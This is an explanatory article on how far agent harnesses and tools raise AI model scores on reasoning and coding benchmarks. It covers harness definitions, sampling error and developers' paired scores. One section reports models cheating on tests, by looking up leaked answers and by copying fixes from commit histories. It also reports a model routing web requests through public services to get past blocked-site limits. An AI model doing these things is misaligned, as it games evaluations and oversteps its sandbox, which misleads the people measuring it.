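# How much agent harnesses add to a capable model on reasoning tests and on coding tasks

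## What a harness does and what the tests measure

A large language model takes in text and returns text. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model that uses this text to carry out tasks. It supplies instructions, runs the tools the model requests, passes the results back and ends the session. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenHands are harnesses for models such as Claude and GPT-5.

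Part of a model's published test score may be due to the harness, and how large that part is depends on the kind of task. A model can answer a competition mathematics problem or a physics question by itself in one response, but to repair a fault in a large program it needs a harness to open the files, apply the edits and run the program. A claim that a harness added ten points therefore means something different in mathematics than in programming.

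### The parts of a harness

People use the word "harness" loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes a strict definition with four conditions, all of which must hold while the task is under way. The model must reason, act and observe the result in a loop, rather than answer once and stop. It must have tools to inspect and change something outside itself. The system must manage the context, which is the limited stretch of text the model can take in at one time. And at least one control must work whether or not the model follows its instructions, such as a limit on steps or a check that runs the program's tests. Memory that lasts from one session to the next is common, but de Macedo counts it as optional.

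*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one harness that builds its instructions, the "system prompt", from modules: an identity for the agent, stored memories, guidance on each tool, facts about the machine, behavioural rules and descriptions of special skills. Its tools read, write and search files, run shell commands, fetch web pages and start additional agents.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, classes stopping rules and retries as part of the control loop. They may matter a good deal. On Scale Labs' leaderboard for *SWE-Bench Pro*, a coding test, some models had a limit of 50 turns and a cap on cost, while others had 250 turns and no cap. Scale Labs first reported 23.3% for GPT-5 and later listed the same model, at high reasoning effort, at 41.78%. The turn limit, the cost cap and the reasoning setting may each have contributed to the increase.

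By de Macedo's definition, letting a model run Python is not enough to make a harness, because tool access is only one component. Many published scores "with tools" come with little information about the other components. The word also has an older sense. An evaluation harness is the program that gives a model test questions and marks its answers after it has finished, whereas an agent harness acts during the task.

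### One question through a model and through a loop

*GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from the model-testing company Vals AI, includes a sample question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart: 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts.

When the model is tested alone, the evaluator sends one prompt with the question, the four choices, a request to reason step by step and a required answer format. The model may reason at length. It might recall that a short-lived state has an energy spread of roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime. That gives about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the first state and a tenth of that for the second. The energy gap between the states has to exceed both spreads, and 10⁻⁴ is the only choice that does. The attempt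 ends once the model has written the letter of its choice and a short script has extracted it from the text.

*Agents' Last Exam* describes how a harness runs the same model in a loop. The harness sets up the system prompt and the list of tools, assembles the conversation so far and calls the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as Python to do the division. If it requests Python, the harness runs the code, collects the result and compresses the history if the accumulated text has passed a threshold. It then calls the model again with the result included. The loop continues until the model gives a final answer or a stopping rule ends it.

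The loop helps very little on this question because the division is trivial. It would help more on a problem with ten thousand cases to enumerate, or one that depends on a fact the model lacks. It also adds new ways to fail. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) traced one model, Qwen3.5-27B, through three harnesses on the same question from another reasoning test. In OpenClaw, the model recovered from a computation error. In ZeroClaw, it carried on after the harness refused a shell command. In OpenCode, the shell results went straight into its context. All three runs reached the same answer.

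### AIME and GPQA Diamond

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest run by the Mathematical Association of America for strong US high-school students. Entrants have three hours to answer 15 questions. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guesses are rarely right and marking needs no judgement. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026*, a ready-made version for testing models, combines the year's two papers into 30 problems.

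The median human entrant gets four to six of the 15 problems right, according to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026). The best model on that page, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 98.13% in April 2026. Vals AI ran each of the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025 eight times, so the score amounts to nine wrong answers in 480 attempts. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models.

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of multiple-choice science questions. Its "Diamond" subset contains the 198 questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts got right. PhD experts score 65% on GPQA and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which also covers other tests. Random guessing scores about 25%.

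Vals AI has retired this test too. The top score there on September 1, 2026 was 95.45%, equivalent to 189 of 198 questions, and more than 30 models scored above 88%. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had already described GPQA as "clearly saturated" in May in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), meaning that the best systems score so close to the top that the test no longer separates them. This makes it hard to use the test to study harnesses, because a harness can add at most nine correct answers to a model that already gets 189.

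### SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to produce a change. It succeeds if tests that failed before the change now pass and tests that passed before still do. The model never sees those tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to make the set in 2024, and explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

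One reason was faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs and found that 59.4% had serious defects in the tests or the problem description. The other reason was contamination, as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory.

Scores have kept rising despite the audit's findings. R&D World (2026), drawing on Anthropic's own documentation, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the audit. If about 82 of the 500 problems were close to impossible to pass fairly, a fair score would top out near 84%, and Mythos 5 must have passed around 60 of the 82. Perhaps more of the problems could be passed fairly than the reviewers thought, or the models remembered the fixes. If they remembered the fixes, the test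 is also less useful for comparing two harnesses, because a model that recalls a fix will tend to pass with either one.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to be the replacement. It has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. The best score that Scale Labs lists is 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1 in a small standard harness, but its list lacks the newest models. R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 80.3%. OpenAI recommended the test in February and later withdrew its support. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so a score of 80.3% is again higher than a model could reach on the sound tasks alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models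 copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. A model can only do this if it has tools to read the history.

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands on a computer, such as system administration, data processing and model training. Its maintainers revise it often. Terminal-Bench (2026), which announced version 2.1 in May, describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 12.1% higher after the repairs, although they changed neither the model nor the harness.

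Version 2.1 is now close to saturation. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports a top score of 87.64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 87.27% for GPT-6 Astra, both in the Terminus 2 harness. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives GPT-6 Astra 87.4% in Codex CLI, its developer's own harness. Scores this high leave little room for even a real difference between harnesses to show.

Version 3.0 was far harder. The Terminal-Bench team reports that Fable 5's score dropped from 83.8% to 33.8%. For version 4.0, the team removed eight of the 74 tasks, fixed 19 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. It removed only two of the eight because they were saturated, which the team defines as all the latest models solving the task five times out of five. Artificial Analysis ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first on version 4.0 with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. This is the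 only test described here on which the top models still have a lot of room to improve.

### Why the baselines differ

A harness gain is a model's score in a harness minus the same model's score in some baseline condition. On AIME the obvious baseline is the model alone, but SWE-bench has no obvious baseline. An evaluator could paste some files into a prompt and ask for a corrected version in one response, but choosing the files is a large part of the job, and the model would get no test results. Even this is impossible on many Terminal-Bench tasks, because the model has to produce a database snapshot or a working program rather than text.

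Zhou and colleagues compared three harnesses on five answer-based tests, including AIME and GPQA Diamond. The baseline for these tests was "Direct", which meant one response per attempt and no tools. They also used two interactive tests, where the baseline was another harness. This was SWE-Agent for a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified and terminus-2 for Terminal-Bench 2.

In such a study, a five-point gain on AIME is measured against using no harness, while the same gain on SWE-bench is measured against SWE-Agent, which already supplies a loop, tools and instructions. Epoch AI also compares one harness with another when it reports that changing the harness moves SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 15%.

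On coding tasks, an experimenter can measure how much a model's score rises when a better harness replaces a plainer one. Subtraction can't divide the credit between the harness and the model, because neither can do anything on these tasks without the other. If the model-alone score were set to zero, a model that reaches 80% in a harness would show a gain of 80 points, and harnesses would seem to matter far more for coding than for mathematics. But the harness would also score zero without a model, so the same reasoning would credit all 80 points to the model.

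The tests also differ in headroom, or room for improvement. A model that scores 90% on AIME without a harness can gain at most 10 points from one and could lose up to 90. A harness that raises the score to 95% halves the model's errors, but that gain looks small next to a 15-point gain on a coding test, even if the model started at 50% there and still fails more than a third of the tasks.

### Sampling error and repeated attempts

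Small gains are also hard to tell from luck, particularly on short tests. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly in a single run, the standard error of that score is

sqrt(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.9 on the 30 problems of one year's AIME, the standard error is sqrt(0.09/30), or 5.5 percentage points. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond it is sqrt(0.09/198), or 2.1 points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors on either side, so a single AIME score of 90% is compatible with anything from about 80% to nearly 100%. (The approximation is rough this close to 100%.) One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Coding scores are uncertain too. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a single run at 67.2% has a standard error of 5.8 points, which is more than the gap between the first and third models.

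Testers respond by running the test many times. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and on its mock AIME. This helps, but only with part of the error. Luck enters a score in two ways: a model may solve a given problem on one attempt and miss it on the next, and the test may happen to contain problems that suit the model. Write q for the chance that the model solves a particular problem on one attempt, V for the variance of q across problems, and W for the average of q(1 − q). Then p(1 − p) = V + W, and with k independent attempts at every problem the standard error becomes

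sqrt((V + W/k)/n).

More attempts shrink W/k towards zero but don't change V. For example, a hypothetical model that always solves 24 of 30 problems and solves each of the other six half the time would average 90%, with W = 0.05 and V = 0.04.

| Attempts per problem | Standard error as an estimate for similar problems | Standard error for these 30 problems only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 points | 4.1 points |
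| 4 | 4.2 points | 2.0 points |
| 16 | 3.8 points | 1.0 point |
| No limit | 3.7 points | 0 |

Sixteen attempts at each problem are quite good evidence about whether a harness helps on this year's AIME, if the model alone also gets sixteen attempts at the same problems. They are much weaker evidence about mathematics in general. They also don't correct faults that affect every run, such as a wrong answer key or a service that cuts long responses short, or the upward bias that comes from picking the best result among many harnesses.

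Repeated attempts also allow more than one kind of score. Avg@k is the average accuracy over k attempts per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. The invented model above has an Avg@4 of 90% and an expected Pass@4 of almost 99%. Comparing a harness's Pass@4 with the model's single-attempt score would therefore show a gain of about nine points even if the harness didn't help at all. A high Pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the right answer among the k attempts, which a student or scientist with a new problem often can't do.

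Avg@4 and Pass@4 can move in opposite directions. Zhou and colleagues ran the model Kimi-K2.6 in the OpenCode harness four times on each of the 30 problems of AIME 2026. With the default setup, it got 104 of 120 attempts right (an Avg@4 of 86.7%) and solved all 30 problems at least once (a Pass@4 of 100%). When they removed the tool descriptions and related instructions, it got 116 attempts right (96.7%) but solved only 29 problems (96.7%). The version without tools was better for someone who will ask once and trust the answer.

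Even without a harness, the wording of the prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, might also shift a score. Among common testing programs, some use prompts that call for step-by-step reasoning and one calls for only a letter, while default temperatures range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. This spread is unsurprising, since one standard error at 77% on 198 questions is 3.0 points. Epoch AI also saw variation of this size without changing the implementation.

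Settings could still affect scores despite that result, because a true difference of three points would have been very hard to detect. Older models also seem to have been more sensitive to settings. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but could not determine which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

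## Developers' published scores with and without tools

Developers usually publish a report with each model they release, called a model card or system card, that includes scores on many tests. For some tests, they give one score without tools and one with them. These pairs are the most direct public evidence of what tools add to the best models, because the developer runs the same model both times and has a strong incentive to get the best performance from it. The pairs show only the effect of tool access, not of the rest of the harness.

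Most of the score pairs published in 2026 are for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, some with images. Its makers wanted questions that specialists find hard and that a quick web search won't answer. The pairs for AIME date from 2025, and the autumn 2026 reports on Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 don't include AIME.

### The pairs

The newest pairs of scores are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same trained model with different safeguards. On HLE, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with reasoning alone and then with web search, page fetching, and code execution. Both conditions had a limit of one million tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic also reports a pair for ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. MathArena, which maintains the test,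 drew the problems from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026.

A summary page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* gives figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists HLE scores with and without search and code tools for five models from three companies.

Anthropic published AIME 2025 scores with and without tools for Claude Opus 4.5. A table that a reader copied from Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has two more such pairs. For OpenAI's o3, the two scores come from different companies. OpenAI (2025) reported 98.4% with a Python interpreter, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) lists 88.9%, apparently without tools.

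| Model and date of report | Test | Tools | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Errors removed | Attempts per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Sept 2026 | HLE | Search, fetch, code | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5, Sept 2026 | HLE | Search, fetch, code | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, Sept 2026 | HLE | Search, fetch, code | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% | – |
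| Claude Mythos 5.1, Sept 2026 | ArXivMath | Not specified | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 | 29% | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Apr 2026 | HLE | Search, fetch, code | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 2026 | HLE | Search, code | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 | 13% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | HLE | Search, code | 40.0% | 53.1% | 13.1 | 22% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Feb 2026 | HLE | Search, code | 37.5% | 45.8% | 8.3 | 13% | – |
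| GPT-5.2, Feb 2026 | HLE | Search, code | 34.5% | 45.5% | 11.0 | 17% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Feb 2026 | HLE | Search, code | 33.2% | 49.0% | 15.8 | 24% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | AIME 2025 | Python | 92.8% | 100% | 7.2 | 100% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Nov 2025 | AIME 2025 | Code | 95.0% | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Nov 2025 | AIME 2025 | Code | 87.0% | 100% | 13.0 | 100% | – |
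| o3, Apr 2025 | AIME 2025 | Python | 88.9% | 98.4% | 9.5 | 86% | – |

"Errors removed" is the gain divided by the share of questions the model failed without tools. A dash means the source doesn't give the number of attempts.

### Gains on each test

As expected, tools have little room to raise scores on AIME, because models already score close to the maximum. The published scores fit two other reasonable expectations less well. One is that tools add little on GPQA Diamond, whose questions skilled non-experts get wrong even with web access. The other is that tools help most on HLE, where search can supply facts that the model lacks.

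None of these reports gives GPQA scores both with and without tools. Google DeepMind reports 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, labelled "no tools". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 96.0% and doesn't mention tools. These scores don't show how much tools add, though Gemini 3.1 Pro could gain at most 5.7 points. The reports also lack paired scores for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI reports a single score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part.

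The published GPQA scores seem accurate. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with the one Epoch AI had measured. The models were released between 2023 and 2025. No difference was statistically significant, and the largest was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. With standard errors of two to three points, this check could have missed a small exaggeration, though probably not a large one. It doesn't cover HLE, where the search engine and the list of blocked sites can also affect the score.

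On AIME, three of the four models scored 100% with tools, so their gains were limited to the points they had missed without tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 13 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained five because Sonnet started lower, so the difference isn't evidence that Sonnet uses Python better.

One AIME question shows why code helps so much. The task is to find the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. Since 2025 has 15 divisors, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets, and a short program can check them all in well under a second. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that a computer "meaningfully reduces the difficulty" of the exam, and warned readers not to compare its scores with Python to other models' scores without tools.

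Anthropic's published transcript of Opus 4.5 on this question also shows a weakness of the baseline. Without tools, the model made a slip and arrived at 27,903/32,768, which would make the answer 60,671, but it then wrote the correct answer, 237 (the true fraction is 109/128). Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation and found rephrased AIME questions and solutions in the training data. Memorised answers can raise the score without tools and leave less for Python to add, so the 7.2-point gain may underestimate what Python adds on new problems of the same kind.

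ArXivMath has newer and harder problems, but the gain there is too small to interpret. With tools, 184 of 196 attempts were correct, compared with 179 without them. Chance variation across attempts could give that difference a standard error of up to 2.6 points, about as large as the gain. Anthropic also can't rule out that some of the abstracts were in the training data.

The HLE gains are more statistically reliable than the AIME gains. A single run on HLE's 2,500 questions has a standard error of about one point, so even the smallest gain, 4.1 points, is unlikely to be luck. But the HLE gains are not clearly larger, ranging from 4.1 to 15.8 points compared with 5.0 to 13.0 on AIME. Tools removed between a tenth and a quarter of the models' errors on HLE, and nearly all their errors on AIME.

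Search may well account for much of the improvement on HLE, but the models had search and code together, so the paired scores don't show how much each contributed. A newer model made more difference than tools did. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools, 7.8 points more than Opus 4.6 had scored with tools seven months earlier.

Tools can add far more than this on a test that scores only answers. Surge AI's Chartography test has 100 tasks that involve reading values from specialised charts such as contour maps and wind roses. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the image and run code on it, so the tools removed about three quarters of its errors. Opus 5 rose from 29.6% to 83.0%. Both models could reason at maximum effort with or without tools, so the gains apparently came from examining the image more closely, not from more thinking. Tools seem to help more when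 they supply something the model needs and can't easily produce by itself, and Python does much less of that on a philosophy or history question than on a chart.

### Points, errors and odds

Whether a gain is "little" depends on the scale. With Python, o3 went from 88.9% to 98.4% on AIME 2025, a gain of 9.5 points. Its error rate fell from 11.1% to 1.6%, so about 86% of its errors disappeared. A third measure uses the odds of success,

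p/(1 − p),

which is the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds for o3 rose from 0.889/0.111, or about 8.0, to 0.984/0.016, or 61.5. That is an increase by a factor of about 7.7.

On SWE-bench Pro, one model scored 45.9% with one harness and 55.4% with another. This gain is also 9.5 points, but it is much smaller on the other two scales.

| Measure | 88.9% to 98.4% | 45.9% to 55.4% |
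|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Errors removed | 86% | 18% |
| Factor by which the odds rise | 7.7 | 1.5 |

Percentage points show how many more questions out of a hundred the model will get right. The reduction in errors matters more to someone who has to find and correct every wrong answer. For example, o3 makes one mistake with Python for every seven it makes without it. Odds are useful for comparing gains that start from different levels, because in a common statistical model of test-taking, a fixed increase in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, easy or hard.

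When a score is close to 100%, a small change in it has a large effect on the odds. If o3's true score with Python were 97.4%, the odds would have risen by a factor of 4.7, and if it were 99.4%, by a factor of 20.7. On a 30-problem exam, one percentage point is less than a third of a problem. Changing the SWE-bench Pro score by one point either way would keep its factor between 1.4 and 1.5. For the three models that reached 100% on AIME with tools, the odds are infinite, so the factor is meaningless.

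The choice of scale can also change which test shows the larger gain from tools. Tools raised the Claude 5.1 model's score by 4.1 points on HLE and 2.6 points on ArXivMath. But they removed 10% of the errors on HLE and 29% on ArXivMath, and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.2 and 1.5, respectively. The claim that harnesses do little for reasoning and a lot for coding is therefore incomplete without a stated scale.

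### Answers found through search

Websites host copies of HLE's questions and answers, so a model with search can find an answer without solving the problem. A Python interpreter without internet access doesn't create this risk. Memorised answers may raise scores both with and without tools, but answers found online raise only the score with tools, and that increase looks exactly like a benefit of search.

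OpenAI dealt with this in April 2025 by blocking websites on which it had seen models cheat. It also had a second model read every attempt, and counted an attempt as wrong if it relied on a page whose main purpose was to give the exact answer. Attempts could still use a textbook or scholarly article that happened to contain the answer. Most of the attempts that failed this check were on problems whose exact solutions appeared on several sites unrelated to HLE. OpenAI didn't publish the number of such attempts.

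Google also blocks sites that might contain answers, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). For Opus 4.5, Anthropic flagged every correct answer for which the model had visited a known answer site or come across the phrase "last exam", and any that another Claude model identified as suspicious. Staff then reviewed the flagged transcripts by hand and marked the confirmed cases wrong. Anthropic cautioned that its checks on older Claude models had been weaker, so some of their scores may be too high.

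The one published measurement of how much better cheating detection changes a score is in the changelog to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report (2026). An improved detector found three more cases of cheating on HLE with tools, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. Three questions out of 2,500 are worth 0.12 points, while tools added about 13 points, or some 325 questions. Undetected leaks would have to be about a hundred times as common as the newly found ones to explain that gain. To explain Fable 5.1's gain, they would have to cover about 100 questions. Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although neither detector can count the cases it misses.

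Blocking sites can also fail if a model can send web requests through an outside service. In internal tests, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for fetching any web address could write JavaScript and pass it to public web services, which would run it outside Anthropic's closed environment and make whatever web requests the code specified. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, for instance in search results.

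The precautions can also make tools look less useful than they are. A model that finds a leaked answer gets no credit even if it could have solved the question unaided, and blocked sites may hold legitimate material. If the checks are strict, they could lower the score more than the remaining leaks raise it.

### Other differences between the two scores

Some pairs of scores differ in more than tool access. The table above omits Anthropic's HLE scores for Opus 4.5 because one was measured with reasoning but no tools, and the other with tools but no reasoning. On FigQA, a test on figures from biology papers, Opus 4.5 rose from 54.9% to 69.2%, but Anthropic had added both a cropping tool and a budget of 32,768 tokens for reasoning, so these two scores don't show how much the cropping tool contributed.

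Extra computation is harder to rule out as a cause of the gains with tools. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens on HLE, and its harness compressed the conversation every 50,000 tokens to make room. Fable 5.1 could use up to one million, without compression. These differences may partly explain why Mythos Preview gained 7.9 points and Fable 5.1 gained 4.1. Even under the same token limit, a model that reads search results and runs programs will often process more text than one that only reasons.

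Differences in testing can change a score as much as adding tools does. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Fable 5 at 53% on HLE, almost five points below Anthropic's score for the same model without tools. In its run, the model refused or handed over to a fallback on 9% of the tasks. Anthropic's own figures also vary. A reader's list of results from the June *System Card* has Mythos 5 at 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, while the September figures are 57.8% and 63.8%. The later figures may be for Fable 5, which has the same weights but stricter safeguards. Taking both scores from a single report avoids some of these problems, but the two o3 scores come from different companies' reports.

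Scores that aren't labeled as with or without tools can mislead readers who combine tables. Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 lists Fable 5.1 at 46.2% on Chartography, with no note about tools. Anthropic reports 42.6% for that model without tools and 86.2% with them, so the 46.2% is probably without tools. A reader who assumed it included tools would conclude that cropping and code hardly help.

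Developers also choose which scores to publish. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports HLE only with tools, at 57.2%, so readers can't calculate the gain. It also reports the highest score across reasoning-effort settings, which favours lucky runs when several settings perform about equally well. Google DeepMind reports only one HLE-Diamond score for each Gemini 4 model, but it reports results with two harnesses on SWE-sweep, a coding test. A developer may omit a comparison with and without tools because the test is saturated or the gain was disappointing, and readers can't tell which. The published comparisons may therefore overstate how much tools usually help.

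Part of the apparent gain from tools may also come from the model's training. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o3 how and when to use tools, and a model without that training might gain much less from the same Python interpreter. Removing the interpreter could also put o3 at an unusual disadvantage if the model has learned to use it for calculations that it would otherwise have worked through carefully. In that case, 88.9% would understate what the same model could have scored without tools after different training, and some of the 9.5-point gain would reflect o3's dependence on the interpreter.

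## Experiments that switch tools on and off

Developers' paired scores don't show how much of a gain comes from the tools, how much from training the model to use them and how much from extra computation. Researchers have tried to separate these by running models with and without a Python interpreter under fixed limits on tokens and tool calls. For models the researchers class as frontier, the results range from a gain of 52 points to a loss of almost 48. Much of that spread comes from what the problems require and how the researchers selected them.

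### How running code helps

A language model does arithmetic by writing it out, so a long calculation gives it many chances to make a mistake. Python does the same calculation exactly. It can also check every possibility, as with the 32,768 sets of divisors in the AIME question about 2025. A constraint solver can handle searches too large to check one possibility at a time. The model states the rules of a problem, for instance that no two queens on a chessboard may attack each other. The solver then rules out whole groups of arrangements at once until it finds one that obeys the rules or proves that none exists.

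In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) describe a model that used code for more than arithmetic. On one geometry problem, it derived an equation by hand and had Python loop over every pair of values for two parameters to see which pairs gave a solution. On another, it guessed √3 from a simple case, checked the guess numerically on other cases and then looked for a proof.

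Code doesn't help if the idea behind it is wrong. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a counting problem on which Qwen3-30B-Thinking arrived at 2420/32, or 75.625, which can't be a number of arrangements. The model called Python once, as a final check, but its program used the same mistaken assumptions, and integer division rounded the result down to 75. The correct answer was 88.

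Many GPQA Diamond questions require little computation. Predicting which compound a reaction produces, for example, depends mainly on knowing the mechanism, and a Python interpreter without internet access contains very little chemistry. *ToolLibGen* (2025) found that tools improved question answering only when they contained useful knowledge or methods, and that a plain interpreter did not always beat step-by-step reasoning. Even in mathematics, knowledge can matter more than computation. On the research-level problems of *IMProofBench* (2025), web search raised GPT-5's accuracy by up to 8.4%, while a code interpreter could lower it by 10%. The paper suggests that GPT-5 may have treated mathematical problems as programming tasks when given the interpreter.

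### What a model can do within a token limit

Lin and Xu also give a formal argument that tools widen the range of problems a model can solve. They call a strategy for a problem x feasible within a budget of B tokens if at least one possible run y carries it out, with

M(y | x) > 0 and cost(y) ≤ B.

Here M(y | x) is the probability that the model produces the run, and cost(y) is the total number of tokens in the prompt, the model's output and the exchange with the tool. Their theorem is that, for any budget, there is a problem large enough that tools add at least one feasible strategy and remove none.

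A model with tools can do anything a text-only model can, because it can choose not to call them. A text-only model has to write out every step of an algorithm, so the number of tokens it needs grows with the size of the problem. A model with tools can write a loop instead, which is about as long for ten million cases as for a hundred. If each case took ten tokens to check, a text-only model limited to 16,384 tokens could check about 1,600 cases.

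A related theorem removes the budget and uses a function whose output looks random, like an idealised cryptographic hash. Without the tool, a model has to guess the m-bit output instead of looking it up, which makes the same correct run less likely by a factor of 2ᵐ.

These results rest on assumptions that limit what they imply for test scores. They assume that both conditions use the same model, that the tool always returns the right output, and that the text-only model follows the same algorithm as the program. On a competition problem, however, a text-only model can often find a formula that makes the enumeration unnecessary, and AIME problems are written with such shortcuts in mind. The budget counts tokens but not running time, so a ten-line program that would take a century to run still counts as feasible. Most importantly, a strategy counts as feasible if the model has any chance of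 using it, so giving a model tools could make it choose good text-only strategies less often and lower its average score without contradicting the theorem.

Lin and Xu trained a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to use Python and compared it with the original model without tools. Each had 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. Only the version with tools ever solved 15.4% of the problems, compared with 1.8% that only the original solved. The version with tools was also ahead by about nine points on the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to a standard algorithm.

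This comparison mixes the effect of tools with the effect of training. Lin and Xu have a partial answer, since earlier research found that text-only training mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and lets it solve few new ones. But a model that solves a problem only once in 256 attempts will usually fail when given a single attempt.

### Puzzles suited to a solver

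Tools should help most on puzzles with many interacting constraints. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 329 such puzzles for *MathConstraint*, including magic squares, graph colourings and scheduling problems. A model must either give an arrangement that meets every condition or correctly state that none exists, and a program checks the answer. Twelve models attempted the set once without tools and once with Python and constraint solvers, which they could use for up to eight rounds of tool calls.

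| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | +14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | +35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | +52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | +21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | +37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | +2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | +2 |
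| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | +19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | +24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | +23 |

The 28-point average gain in the paper's abstract covers only the first six models, which Pati and colleagues call the frontier group. The other six gained 11 points on average. Each score has a standard error of up to 2.8 points, so the three smallest changes could be due to chance.

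Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most from tools because it often answered correctly that a solution existed but couldn't construct one. Without tools, it was right about whether a solution existed on 72% of the problems, and most of its failures were arrangements that broke a rule. With Python, it could search for an arrangement and test it before submitting.

Pati and colleagues conclude from this case that tools and longer reasoning are "partially fungible", meaning that one can partly replace the other. Sonnet ran without extended thinking, whereas GPT-5.5 reasoned at high effort and gained only 14 points from tools. The token counts fit this idea, since GPT-5.5 used about 2,000 reasoning tokens per problem with tools, down from 8,800 without them, and still scored higher.

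The evidence is fairly thin, though, because no model ran with thinking both on and off. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet differ in many other ways, and gpt-oss-120b gained nothing from tools and used only about 270 reasoning tokens per problem without them. Running Sonnet with extended thinking and no tools would be a much better test.

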